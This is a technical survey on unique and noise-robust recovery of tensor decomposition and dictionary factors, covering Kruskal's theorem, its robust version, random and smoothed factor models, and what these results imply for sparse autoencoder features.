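# Generic identifiability and robust recoverability of tensor and dictionary factors

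## What it means for factors to be unique, stable or recoverable

Many methods in statistics, signal processing and machine learning split data into a sum of simple parts and then give each part a meaning. A chemist interprets a part as the spectrum of one compound, and a researcher who studies a neural network interprets a part as a concept that the network uses. If another set of parts adds up to the same data, the data give no reason to prefer the first set. Identifiability means that exact data determine the parts, except for harmless changes such as reordering them. Real measurements are never exact, so users also need stability, which means that sets of parts that fit the data almost equally well are almost the same. Identifiability alone does not guarantee a useful degree of stability.

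### Tensors and rank-one terms

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index, a matrix has two, and a third-order tensor T has three, with entries T(i, j, k). The outer product a ⊗ b ⊗ c of three vectors is the third-order tensor with entries a(i)b(j)c(k), and it has rank one if it is nonzero. Every tensor is a sum of rank-one tensors, and its rank is the smallest number r of terms in such a sum. A sum with exactly r terms is called a rank decomposition, and the vectors in its terms are called factors.

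*Effective criteria for specific identifiability of tensors and forms* (Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven, 2016) describes how chemists use this to analyse mixtures of fluorescent compounds. They shine light of wavelength j on mixture k and record how much light it emits at wavelength i. These measurements form a tensor, to which each compound contributes one rank-one term, the outer product of its emission spectrum, its excitation spectrum and its concentrations across the mixtures. If chemists can split the tensor into these terms, they can obtain each compound's spectra without separating the compounds in the laboratory.

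If there is only one mixture, the third index disappears and the data form a matrix M = UVᵀ, where the columns of U are the emission spectra and the columns of V are the excitation spectra weighted by concentration. For any invertible matrix Q, M also equals (UQ)(Q⁻¹Vᵀ), so the columns of UQ, which are linear combinations of the columns of U, fit M equally well. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of (1, 0)ᵀ(1, 0) and (0, 1)ᵀ(0, 1), but also of (1, 0)ᵀ(1, −1) and (1, 1)ᵀ(0, 1).

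In the special case where Q is a rotation, statisticians call this the rotation problem. *Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2013) traces it to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. The singular value decomposition, the standard way to factor a matrix, is unique (when the singular values differ) only because it requires the factors to be orthogonal, but the spectra of real compounds have no reason to be orthogonal.

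With a second mixture, the same factors must fit two matrices. Both are weighted sums of a₁b₁ᵀ and a₂b₂ᵀ, and only the weights, which are the concentrations, may differ. If a Q changes the factors but preserves their fit to one matrix, the new factors will usually not fit the other, so a third index can remove the freedom to choose Q. But if the two compounds occur in the same proportion in every mixture, the second matrix is a multiple of the first, so any Q that works for one works for both and the extra measurements do not reduce the freedom.

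Reordering the terms of a decomposition, or scaling one factor in a term up and another down by the same amount, leaves the tensor unchanged. Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024), in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*, illustrate rescaling with a ⊗ b ⊗ c = (2a) ⊗ (b/2) ⊗ c. No theorem can remove these trivial ambiguities, so "unique" always means unique up to reordering and rescaling.

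### Dictionaries and sparse codes

In the other kind of data treated here, each data point combines a few directions from a long list. The list is a dictionary, a matrix A whose columns are the directions. A data point y equals Ax, where the sparse code x has at most k nonzero entries, and the positions of those entries are its support. Dictionaries of interest are usually overcomplete, which means that they have more columns than the data have dimensions. (A tensor is overcomplete in the same sense when it has more terms than the dimension of its factors.)

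The data points form the columns of a matrix Y = AX. Finding A and X from Y is again matrix factorization, and as before, AQ and Q⁻¹X have the same product. But Q⁻¹x is seldom sparse when x is sparse. Requiring sparse codes therefore rules out most choices of Q, and with enough varied data it may rule out all but the trivial ones.

For example, a dictionary in the plane could have columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If every code has one nonzero entry, the data lie on three lines through the origin, and anyone could read the dictionary off a plot with enough points. If codes may have two nonzero entries, any dictionary with two linearly independent columns fits any data, because those columns span the plane. Even someone who knew the dictionary could not tell whether the point (1, 1) was the first column plus the second, or the third column alone.

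That last failure concerns the codes, not the dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) distinguishes sparse coding, which solves for x with the dictionary fixed, from dictionary learning, which solves for both. A method can get the dictionary's columns right and still leave the codes ambiguous. The trivial ambiguities carry over from tensors, and if the columns have length one, as is conventional, only their order and signs remain free.

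### Four claims about uniqueness

The claim that a decomposition "is unique" can have several meanings, and it helps to state what each meaning quantifies over. Let the tensor T be a sum of r rank-one terms.

A given decomposition of a tensor T into r terms is specifically identifiable if every decomposition of T into r terms consists of the same r terms. Proving this requires examining the actual factors. The best-known tool is Kruskal's condition, which uses, for each factor matrix, the largest k such that any k columns are linearly independent.

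Generic identifiability is a claim about a whole format, for instance all sums of r terms of size 10 × 10 × 10. It means that there is a nonzero polynomial P in the entries of the factors such that the decomposition is unique whenever P ≠ 0. The zero set of P has measure zero, so almost every decomposition of that format is unique. Generic identifiability covers far more tensors than a statement about one tensor, but it does not guarantee uniqueness for any particular tensor, so the two kinds of statement can be ranked by strength only loosely.

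Chiantini and colleagues illustrate the difference with the tensor a ⊗ a ⊗ a + b ⊗ b ⊗ a. Its terms share their third factor, like two compounds that always occur in the same proportion, so replacing a and b in the first two positions with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 leaves the sum unchanged. A test that only counts the terms, and answers "identifiable" whenever the generic claim holds for that number, would be wrong about this tensor. Yet it would be right with probability one on factors drawn from any probability density, because the exceptional set has probability zero. Chiantini and colleagues use essentially this test as the baseline that a practical criterion for specific identifiability has to beat.

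Both claims assume that T is known exactly. In statistics, T is often a table of moments, such as the average of x ⊗ x ⊗ x over a population, which a finite sample can only approximate. Vijayaraghavan (2020), in *Efficient Tensor Decomposition*, notes that estimating even a simple average to within ε typically takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. A method limited to polynomially many samples must therefore tolerate an error in T of one over a polynomial.

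Robust identifiability addresses this situation. It means that for every target accuracy ε′ > 0, an explicit formula gives a tolerance ε > 0 such that every sum of r terms within distance ε of T has factors within ε′ of the true ones, after reordering and rescaling. (The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries, and the competing factors must respect some cap on their length.) The formula matters because, once a decomposition is unique and the lengths are capped, a routine compactness argument already produces some ε for every ε′, but it doesn't show how small that ε is. A tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would be useless in practice. *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan, 2013) therefore requires ε to be smaller than ε′ by at most a polynomial factor, which depends on the size of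 the problem, the lengths of the factors and how close the factors are to being linearly dependent.

The mixtures show that generic uniqueness does not guarantee robust recovery. Suppose two compounds have equal concentrations in the first mixture and concentrations 1 and 1 + δ in the second. If their spectra are independent, the decomposition is unique whenever δ is not zero. But the tensor's distance from the δ = 0 tensor, which has infinitely many decompositions, is proportional to δ. If the instrument's error is larger than that distance, blended spectra that are not close to the true ones fit the readings just as well.

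Efficient recovery requires a single algorithm that works for all factors in some stated class and every ε′ > 0. The algorithm must use a number of noisy samples polynomial in the problem size and 1/ε′, run in polynomial time, and with high probability return factors within ε′ of the true ones. If it also tolerates small errors of any form, robustness within the class follows, because two sets of factors from the class that fit the same noisy tensor must both be close to the algorithm's output.

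The converse fails by definition. Polynomial identifiability requires only that polynomially many samples determine the factors, regardless of computing time, so it can hold even when no fast recovery algorithm is known. Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan use this notion, and their search procedure takes time exponential in the rank.

All four claims also apply to dictionaries, with A and X as the factors and Y in place of T. One must then also specify whether a claim covers the codes X or only the columns of A.

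### Generic, smoothed and random factors

A theorem of any of these kinds holds for some class of factors. Three descriptions of this class are common, and they differ in what they assume about where the factors come from.

Factors are generic if they lie outside the zero set of a fixed nonzero polynomial P. This condition is attractive because it assumes almost nothing. Finitely many properties that each hold generically also hold together generically, since we can multiply their polynomials. The weakness is that P ≠ 0 does not measure distance from the exceptional set, so factors 10⁻¹² away satisfy it just as factors far away do. In the mixture example, every nonzero δ is generic, however small.

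In the smoothed model that Bhaskara and colleagues introduced for tensors, an adversary first chooses all the factors. Independent Gaussian noise with variance ρ²/n then shifts each coordinate, so a factor with n coordinates moves by a distance of about ρ. The algorithm receives the tensor that the shifted factors produce, possibly with a further small error in its entries, and must recover the shifted factors rather than the original ones. A guarantee in this model holds with high probability over the shifts for every choice the adversary might have made, and the resources required may grow polynomially in n and 1/ρ.

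The two sources of noise here have opposite effects. The shift of the factors helps recovery by moving them away from the bad configurations, while the error in the tensor makes recovery harder. For the two mixtures, a shift of typical size ρ leaves the concentrations within t of the same proportion only with probability of order t/ρ, whatever δ the adversary chose. Vijayaraghavan calls the model the quantitative analogue of genericity, which seems right, because the generic claim is that the factors miss the exceptional set, and the smoothed model estimates by how much.

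Random factors are drawn from a fixed distribution specified in the theorem, such as independent Gaussian vectors or uniform points on a sphere. This is by far the strongest of the three assumptions. In high dimensions such vectors are nearly orthogonal, and Kothari and colleagues point out that algorithms for random tensors depend on the randomness in an essential way. A theorem about random factors may therefore be of little use for factors produced by a real-world process, because those may well overlap.

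### Sparse autoencoders

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every word or piece of a word. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network from its internal workings, requires dividing these vectors into units. One popular hypothesis is that each activation is a sum of a few directions, each representing one feature of the input, drawn from a set that contains more directions than the activation has dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 treatment of deep learning theory, notes that this hypothesis uses the same mathematical template as classical sparse coding, with activations in place of images or sounds.

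Under this hypothesis, the activation is y, the feature directions are the columns of A, and the strengths of the active features are x.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of activations to find such a dictionary. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a simple function that sets most of the results to zero, which gives the sparse code. Its decoder multiplies the code by a second matrix, whose columns are the learned dictionary, and adds another constant vector to rebuild the activation. Training lowers the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus, in the standard version, a penalty on the size of the code. Other versions keep only the k largest entries of the code instead. Classical methods run a new search for the code of each data point, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say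 in *Understanding AI from the Inside* does not scale to modern language models. The encoder instead estimates the code in one quick step.

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a network's "true features". In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, and they dispute that SAEs find such a set. The four claims bear on the word "unique". An SAE is trained on a finite sample of activations and reconstructs them only approximately, so a theorem that assumes exact data does not by itself cover the SAE's dictionary, even if the theorem holds for almost every dictionary. Supporting a claim of uniqueness would take a bound on how far apart two dictionaries can be when both fit the activations about as well as trained SAEs do. Without such a bound, it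 is sensible to follow the advice of Barez and colleagues and present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features.

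## Kruskal's uniqueness theorem and its robust version

Tensors have the kind of bound that sparse autoencoders lack. It is a robust version of a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in 1977, which gives an explicit condition under which a given decomposition is unique. The two theorems have nearly the same hypothesis. But for random factors at the highest rank that Kruskal's theorem covers, his theorem applies with probability one, while the robust version almost never gives a useful bound.

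### Kruskal's condition

Let T be a sum of R rank-one terms a_r ⊗ b_r ⊗ c_r, and let A, B and C be the matrices whose columns are the a_r, the b_r and the c_r. The Kruskal rank of A, written k_A, is the largest k such that every set of k columns of A is linearly independent. It can be far below the ordinary rank, because a single pair of parallel columns brings it down to 1. Kruskal proved that if

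k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2,

then T has rank exactly R and has no other decomposition into R terms. Rhodes (2013), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, traces the theorem to a psychometric model with hidden classes and proves it over any field, so it covers real and complex factors alike.

No Kruskal rank can exceed R, so the condition requires all three to be at least 2. This excludes the earlier example a ⊗ a ⊗ a + b ⊗ b ⊗ a, whose third factors are parallel. If A and B both have linearly independent columns, then k_A = k_B = R and k_C ≥ 2 is enough, as in the earlier mixtures of two fluorescent compounds.

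For a case with more terms than dimensions, take the 4 × 4 × 4 tensor with 2 in its four diagonal positions and 1 everywhere else. It is the sum of five terms, v ⊗ v ⊗ v for each of the vectors

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1).

All three factor matrices have these five vectors as columns. Any four of the vectors are linearly independent, but all five together are dependent, so each matrix has Kruskal rank 4. The three Kruskal ranks sum to 12 = 2·5 + 2, so Kruskal's condition holds with equality. The tensor therefore has rank 5, and its decomposition into five rank-one terms is unique up to the order of the terms.

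If the last vector is instead (1, 1, 0, 0), it is the sum of the first two, so the Kruskal ranks drop to 2 and their sum to 6. Uniqueness fails here. The first, second and fifth terms involve only the first two coordinates, and two terms can replace all three: 0.106 v ⊗ v ⊗ v with v = (1, 2.618, 0, 0), and 1.894 w ⊗ w ⊗ w with w = (1, 0.382, 0, 0), where the numbers are rounded. The tensor therefore has rank at most four. Uniqueness can still hold in other cases where Kruskal's condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Rhodes notes.

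### Why the condition gives uniqueness

Kruskal's own proof took 16 pages. Landsberg (2009), in *Kruskal's theorem*, reduced it to two, mostly by avoiding coordinates.

Suppose that T has a second decomposition into R terms, with factor matrices A′, B′ and C′. (Splitting a term in two turns a shorter decomposition into one with R terms.) Choose a vector z, multiply the k-th slice of T along the third index by z(k), and add up the slices. The result is a matrix M(z), and the two decompositions give two expressions for it:

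M(z) = Σ (z·c_r) a_r b_rᵀ = Σ (z·c′_r) a′_r b′_rᵀ.

If z is orthogonal to most columns of C′, the right-hand sum has few nonzero terms, so M(z) has low rank. We want to show that z is then orthogonal to at least as many columns of C.

The permutation lemma uses such counts to match the columns of C with those of C′. Let m be the rank of C′. Assume that no two columns of C are parallel, and that every hyperplane containing at least m − 1 columns of C′ contains at least as many columns of C as of C′. Then the columns of C are the columns of C′, reordered and rescaled.

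The proof of the lemma works down from hyperplanes to lines, one dimension at a time. Take a subspace V spanned by columns of C′, and consider all subspaces one dimension larger that contain V and are also spanned by columns of C′. Each column of C′ outside V lies in exactly one of these larger subspaces, and each column of C outside V lies in at most one. We already know that each larger subspace contains at least as many columns of C as of C′, and adding up the counts shows that V does too. When V is the line through a column of C′, it therefore contains a column of C, and only one because no two columns of C are parallel. Both matrices have R columns, so the columns match one to one.

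Take any z for which exactly t of the numbers z·c′_r are nonzero, where t ≤ R − k_C + 1. Then M(z) has rank at most t. Let s be the number of nonzero z·c_r. To apply the lemma, we must show that s ≤ t.

If s is at most both k_A and k_B, the columns of A and of B that appear in M(z) are linearly independent, so M(z) has rank s and therefore s ≤ t. If s exceeds k_A or k_B, some of these columns may depend on others, but M(z) still has rank at least k_A + k_B − R. By Kruskal's inequality, this is at least R − k_C + 2, which is more than t, so this case cannot occur. In the 4 × 4 × 4 example, M(z) would need to have rank at least 4 + 4 − 5 = 3 and also at most 2.

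The same argument works for A and B, so the second decomposition must consist of the same vectors as the first. At this point it might still combine them differently, for instance by pairing a₁ with b₂.

Suppose that a_p and b_p belong to different terms of the second decomposition. Let v be orthogonal to k_A − 1 columns of A other than a_p, and let w be orthogonal to up to k_B − 1 columns of B other than b_p. Kruskal's inequality implies k_A + k_B ≥ R + 2, so we can choose these columns so that every term of the second decomposition contains at least one of them. (If a_p and b_p shared a term, that term would contain no permitted column.) Contracting T with v along the first index and w along the second therefore gives zero.

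In the first decomposition, the same operation gives a linear combination of the columns of C. We can choose v and w so that c_p has a nonzero coefficient and at most R − k_A + 1 coefficients are nonzero. That number is smaller than k_C, so the columns with nonzero coefficients are linearly independent and their combination cannot be zero. This contradiction shows that the permutations for A and B agree, and the same argument applies to C.

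Other proofs avoid the permutation lemma. Rhodes uses induction on R, projecting away columns until two of the matrices have linearly independent columns, which is the easy case. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz, 2026) derives the theorem from the geometry of the set of z for which M(z) has low rank.

### How far the condition reaches

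Harm Derksen proved in 2013 that the inequality is sharp, meaning that the theorem is false if 2R + 2 is replaced with 2R + 1. His example, which reappears in *Toward a generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2018), is a linearly dependent set of rank-one tensors whose proper subsets are all linearly independent.

A case of this kind is easy to build by hand. For λ = 0, 1, …, 7, let v(λ) = (1, λ, λ²), and give the eight tensors v(λ) ⊗ v(λ) ⊗ v(λ) the weights 1, −7, 21, −35, 35, −21, 7 and −1. Every entry of the weighted sum is a seventh difference of a power of λ no higher than the sixth, and such differences vanish, so the sum is zero. Moving four of the terms to the other side gives one 3 × 3 × 3 tensor with two different decompositions into four terms. Any three of the vectors v(λ) are independent, so the Kruskal ranks add up to 9, one less than 2·4 + 2.

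Sharpness means that no weaker inequality in the three Kruskal ranks alone can guarantee uniqueness. Conditions that use more information can still guarantee it in more cases. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) proves a stronger theorem that uses the dimensions of the spans of subsets of the factors.

For generic factors, the condition becomes a simple bound on the rank. Almost every n × R matrix with R ≥ n has Kruskal rank n, so an n × n × n tensor needs 3n ≥ 2R + 2, or

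R ≤ 3n/2 − 1.

Landsberg remarks that uniqueness at R = n is very easy to see, so Kruskal's theorem adds roughly n/2 terms. For n = 100, the theorem applies up to rank 149. Generic tensors still have unique decompositions at much higher ranks, but proving that takes other methods.

### The robust theorem

Kruskal rank depends only on whether columns are independent, not on how close they come to being dependent. If the fifth vector in the 4 × 4 × 4 example is (1, 1, δ, δ), the Kruskal ranks are 4 and the decomposition is unique for every nonzero δ. At δ = 0, the tensor can be written with four terms instead of five. As with the two nearly proportional mixtures, a small δ leaves little room for error. At δ = 0.001, the tensor is only about 0.005 away from the one at δ = 0.

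In their paper on polynomial identifiability, Bhaskara and colleagues therefore replace Kruskal rank with a robust version. For a given number τ, the robust Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest k such that every set of k columns has smallest singular value at least 1/τ. The smallest singular value is the length of the shortest linear combination of the columns whose squared coefficients sum to 1, so it is zero exactly when the columns are linearly dependent. For the original five vectors, the robust Kruskal rank is 4 once τ reaches about 2.2. If the fifth vector is instead (1, 1, δ, δ) with δ = 0.001, τ must reach about 1,700 for the rank to be 4.

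The theorem assumes that the columns of A, B and C have lengths at most L_A, L_B and L_C, and that their robust Kruskal ranks, for thresholds τ_A, τ_B and τ_C, satisfy k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2. Then for every ε′ between 0 and 1 there is a tolerance

ε = ε′ / (R⁶ · P_A · P_B · P_C)

with the following property. Take any A′, B′ and C′ with R columns each, of lengths at most L′_A, L′_B and L′_C, whose tensor is within ε of T. Then there are a permutation matrix Π and diagonal matrices Λ_A, Λ_B and Λ_C such that A′ is within ε′ of AΠΛ_A, and likewise for B′ and C′ with the same Π. The product Λ_AΛ_BΛ_C is within ε′ of the identity. P_A is a fixed polynomial in τ_A, L_A, L′_A and the dimension n_A, and P_B and P_C are the same polynomial in the corresponding quantities for B and C.

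The hypothesis concerns only the true factors. Bhaskara and colleagues prove that the competing factors have the same robust Kruskal ranks, for a larger τ, if they fit well enough. A decomposition with fewer than R terms therefore cannot fit that well, because padding it to R terms with zero columns would give factor matrices of Kruskal rank 0.

The lengths are capped because very large terms can nearly cancel. For orthogonal vectors u and v, the tensor u ⊗ v ⊗ v + v ⊗ u ⊗ v + v ⊗ v ⊗ u has rank three. With w = v + εu, the two-term sum (1/ε)(w ⊗ w ⊗ w − v ⊗ v ⊗ v) comes within order ε of this tensor, but the size of its terms grows like 1/ε. The border rank of a tensor is the smallest number of terms that can approximate it arbitrarily well. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz prove that border rank equals rank whenever k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 1. So fewer than R terms cannot come arbitrarily close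 to a tensor that satisfies Kruskal's condition, even with no cap on their lengths. However, their result gives no rate, which is what matters for noisy data.

### Why the errors do not pile up

Much of Kruskal's proof adapts to noise fairly easily, but the permutation lemma is the hard part. The adaptation counts entries above a threshold instead of nonzero entries and uses singular values instead of ranks.

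The proof goes down through k levels of subspaces. With noise, columns lie only near the subspaces, and a column near two subspaces is somewhat farther from their intersection. Each level multiplies the error by about τn, so the final error is small only if the initial error is below 1/(τn)^k, where k is typically proportional to n. With n = k = 100 and τ = 10, this bound is 10⁻³⁰⁰. No feasible sample is large enough to estimate a tensor that accurately.

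Bhaskara and colleagues avoid this by measuring distance only at the top level. To compare two matrices X and Y, they take each set S of k − 1 columns of X and list the columns of Y within a fixed small distance of the span of S. For a smaller set S, they define the list as the columns of Y that appear on the list of every set of k − 1 columns containing S. The downward induction then shows that each list has exactly as many members as its set S, and it adds no error because it only counts members of finite sets.

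The proof uses geometry again only in its last step. When S is a single column x, its list contains a single column y, and y is close to every span of k − 1 columns that includes x. A lemma shows that a vector close to several such spans is also close to their intersection, with a loss of only 4nτL, where L bounds the column lengths. So y is close to the line through x, with one polynomial loss instead of k successive ones.

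The resulting polynomial can still be very large. To guarantee that the competing factors inherit the robust Kruskal ranks, for example, the proof requires

ε < 1 / (4R⁴ (τ_Aτ_Bτ_C)³ L_A L_B L_C (L′_A L′_B L′_C)²).

With n = 10, R = 14, unit-length factors and τ = 10 for each matrix, the guaranteed tolerance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, not far above the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. The true tolerance may well be much larger, since constants from worst-case proofs are often pessimistic. The theorem establishes how the tolerance scales, but its guarantee is too small to rely on for real measurements of that size.

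### Sample sizes for topic and mixture models

In a simple topic model, each document has one of R topics, and its words are independent draws from that topic's distribution μ_r over a vocabulary of n words. The probability that three words of a random document are i, j and k, in that order, is the (i, j, k) entry of

Σ w_r μ_r ⊗ μ_r ⊗ μ_r,

where w_r is the share of documents on topic r. If the three-word probabilities have a unique decomposition, they determine the topics. Kruskal's theorem can supply that uniqueness for exact probabilities. With estimates from a finite set of documents, a tolerance of ε calls for on the order of 1/ε² documents, so the robust theorem's polynomial tolerance keeps their number polynomial.

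Bhaskara and colleagues state the result for a broader class of models, in which a hidden variable takes one of R values and we observe ℓ vectors that are independent given that value. They assume every value has probability above some γ, and each matrix of conditional means has robust Kruskal rank at least 2R/ℓ + 1. Then, for fixed ℓ, the number of samples needed to estimate all the means and probabilities to within η is polynomial in R, n, τ, 1/γ, 1/η and the largest entry of the data.

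Earlier methods with such guarantees required the R mean vectors to be linearly independent, and they fail even if the vectors span R − 1 dimensions. This restriction matters in speech recognition. Bhaskara and colleagues note that a popular toolkit describes sound by 39 numbers at each moment, while the hidden Markov models that use it have many more than 39 hidden states.

The theorem extends to order-ℓ tensors, where the condition is that the ℓ robust Kruskal ranks sum to at least 2R + ℓ − 1. Longer stretches of data give higher-order tensors, so the factors can be further below full rank. For a topic model with R topics and Kruskal rank δR, where δ is fixed, about 2/δ words per document are enough. The same approach gives polynomial sample sizes for hidden Markov models and for mixtures of R spherical Gaussians in δR dimensions with known variance. But some Gaussian mixtures in two dimensions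 need exponentially many samples.

The exponents in the sample bound are a serious weakness, though. The proof for order ℓ merges two indices at a time, and each time it separates the merged factors, the error bound worsens to its square root. The sample bound therefore contains a polynomial in R, n, 1/γ and 1/η raised to the power 2^ℓ. For δ = 0.1, the proof uses ℓ = 21, and 2²¹ is about two million. The bound is polynomial for fixed δ, but the sample it requires is too large to collect.

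Computing time is a further obstacle. The algorithm of Bhaskara and colleagues uses singular value decompositions to find, for each index, an R-dimensional space that allows a close fit. It then tries every combination of candidate vectors on a fine grid in those spaces, which takes time polynomial in n but exponential in R² log(RL/ε). This search finds a decomposition that fits whether or not Kruskal's condition holds. If the robust theorem's condition holds, the theorem guarantees that this decomposition is close to the true one.

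Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz report that it is still unknown whether Kruskal's theorem has a polynomial-time version. They report that the algorithms from all known algorithmic proofs take longer than polynomial time, and they show that one natural approach leads to an NP-hard problem. Polynomial-time algorithms exist under other assumptions, such as those of the smoothed model.

### Random factors at the limit

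Kruskal's theorem covers generic n × n × n tensors up to rank R = 3n/2 − 1, and at that rank all three Kruskal ranks must equal n. The robust theorem then requires every set of n columns in each of the three matrices to have smallest singular value at least 1/τ. Is τ polynomial in n when the factors are random?

In *The smoothed complexity of Frank-Wolfe methods*, Rademacher and Shu (2020) consider an n × R matrix A of independent standard Gaussian entries, with R/n at least some constant above 1. They show that, with probability exponentially close to 1, some n columns of A form a matrix whose smallest singular value is exponentially small in n.

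The cause is the number of ways to choose columns. Any n − 1 columns span a hyperplane, and a further column is nearly dependent on them if it falls in a thin slab around that hyperplane. A column falls in a slab of half-width ε with probability of order ε. But for n = 100 and R = 149 there are about 10⁴⁰ ways to choose 100 columns, and a comparable number of slabs. If the slabs did not overlap much, together they would cover a sizeable part of the space even for an exponentially small ε.

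Slabs around hyperplanes that share most of their columns overlap heavily, so Rademacher and Shu keep only a subfamily in which any two hyperplanes share relatively few. The subfamily is still exponentially large, and its members behave almost independently. They add up the probabilities of these slabs, subtract those of the pairwise overlaps, and find that the slabs cover a constant share of the Gaussian probability. They build the slabs from only some of the columns. Each remaining column then has a constant chance of landing in a slab, and because the number of remaining columns is proportional to n, at least one almost certainly does. A second theorem in the paper gives a matching lower bound, showing that the smallest singular value is very likely no worse than exponentially small when R is at most a constant multiple of n.

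At R = 3n/2 − 1, a random Gaussian tensor satisfies Kruskal's condition with probability one. Yet the robust theorem gives a polynomial error bound for at most an exponentially small fraction of such tensors, a rarity that Rademacher and Shu call "somewhat surprising". This limits the theorem but does not prove that random tensors are hard to decompose under noise, because one ill-conditioned set of factor columns among 10⁴⁰ may have little effect on the recovery of the factors. Condition numbers measure the factors' sensitivity to noise more directly.

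### How much rank a robust guarantee costs

If k = n is too strong a requirement, one can require a somewhat smaller robust Kruskal rank, which lowers the limit on R. The following estimate of this tradeoff is an original calculation using only standard tools, not a published theorem.

Take one set of k columns of an n × R Gaussian matrix, scaled so that the columns have length about 1. Its smallest singular value can be tiny only if some column lies very close to the span of the other k − 1. The part of a column orthogonal to that span is a Gaussian vector in n − k + 1 dimensions, and it is short only if all n − k + 1 of its coordinates are small at once. The probability that the smallest singular value is below t is therefore at most of order

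(Ct)^(n−k+1),

where C stays constant as long as n − k is a fixed fraction of n. (The argument with distances loses a factor of √k, which a sharper standard estimate recovers.)

For k = n the exponent is 1. A probability of order t cannot make up for exponentially many sets of columns unless t is exponentially small, which agrees with what Rademacher and Shu found. For k ≤ (1 − δ)n, the exponent is more than δn. There are at most 2^R sets of columns, so for Ct below 1 the probability that any of them is bad is at most of order

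2^R · (Ct)^(δn) = (2^(R/n) · (Ct)^δ)^n.

This goes to zero exponentially fast when t is below 2^(−R/(δn))/C. Since R/n is less than 3/2, that threshold depends on δ but not on n. Accepting a Kruskal rank that is smaller by a fixed fraction therefore reduces τ from exponentially large to constant.

If k = (1 − δ)n for all three matrices, Kruskal's inequality becomes R ≤ 3(1 − δ)n/2 − 1. The table shows this bound for large n, and its last column gives the size of τ that the calculation guarantees, up to the constant C.

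| Fraction of Kruskal rank given up (δ) | Largest R, roughly | Size of τ, apart from C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.05n | 11 |
| 0.2 | 1.20n | 64 |
| 0.1 | 1.35n | 12,000 |
| 0.05 | 1.43n | 4 × 10⁸ |
| 0.01 | 1.49n | 5 × 10⁴⁴ |

The rank limit falls only modestly, from 149 terms to 134 for n = 100 and δ = 0.1. The size of τ is a more serious problem, because τ enters the robust theorem at a high power. The tolerance quoted above contains (τ_Aτ_Bτ_C)³, which is about 5 × 10³⁶ for τ = 12,000. Only the first two rows of the table have a τ small enough that it might be usable, and in those rows R exceeds n by just 5 and 20 percent. The true values of τ may be smaller, since the calculation treats every set of columns as a separate risk.

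The polynomial version of robustness allows τ to grow as a fixed power of n. Setting t = n^(−c) in the same bound then shows that the loss of rank, n − k, can be even smaller, of order n/log n. The polynomial version therefore reaches R = 3n/2 minus a term of order n/log n, which is close to the exact limit.

The factors don't have to be purely random. In the smoothed model, with shifts of typical size ρ, the part of a column orthogonal to the span of the others is a fixed vector plus Gaussian noise, and the fixed vector cannot raise the probability that the sum is short. The same calculation therefore works with t/ρ in place of t. So for any fixed δ > 0 and R ≤ 3(1 − δ)n/2 − 1, the shifted factors are robustly identifiable with high probability for any bounded factors the adversary picks, and τ grows only like 1/ρ.

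## Generic identifiability of tensor rank

Kruskal's theorem and its robust version guarantee uniqueness only up to rank about 3n/2. Yet almost every sum of r rank-one n × n × n tensors has a unique decomposition for r up to about n²/3, which is far above 3n/2 when n is large. The proofs use dimension counts from algebraic geometry instead of conditions on individual factors, and for many tensor formats the last step is a computation with random numbers.

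### The critical rank

The three vectors in a rank-one term a ⊗ b ⊗ c have 3n entries between them. Two of these are redundant because of rescaling, so 3n − 2 numbers describe the term. A sum of r terms has r(3n − 2) unknowns, and the entries of the tensor supply n³ equations. When there are more unknowns than equations, the solutions come in continuous families. Uniqueness can therefore hold for almost every sum of r terms only if r is at most the critical rank,

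n³/(3n − 2).

For n = 10, the critical rank is 35.7, while Kruskal's theorem applies only up to rank 14. For n = 100, the two values are about 3,356 and 149.

Almost every n × n × n tensor with complex entries has rank equal to the critical rank rounded up, except when n = 3, where the rank is 5 instead of 4. Chiantini and Ottaviani (2011) credit this result to Volker Strassen and Thomas Lickteig in *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank*. A 10 × 10 × 10 tensor with random complex entries therefore has rank 36 and infinitely many decompositions. Only special tensors with fewer terms, whose rank geometers call subgeneric, can have a unique decomposition.

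In some formats the critical rank is a whole number, so a decomposition of that rank has as many unknowns as equations. Among n × n × n formats with n > 1, this happens only for 2 × 2 × 2, where Kruskal's theorem gives uniqueness at rank 2. Casarotti and Mella (2020), in *Tangential weak defectiveness and generic identifiability*, expect very few formats to have a unique decomposition for almost every tensor, and they rule this out for infinitely many formats of partially symmetric tensors.

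### Secant varieties and Terracini's lemma

A variety is the set of common solutions of some polynomial equations. The rank-one tensors form a variety (together with zero), because a nonzero tensor has rank one exactly when

T(i, j, k) T(i′, j′, k′) = T(i′, j, k) T(i, j′, k′)

for all choices of the indices, and likewise with the second or third index swapped. Geometers call it the Segre variety. Its r-th secant variety consists of all sums of r rank-one tensors and all limits of such sums.

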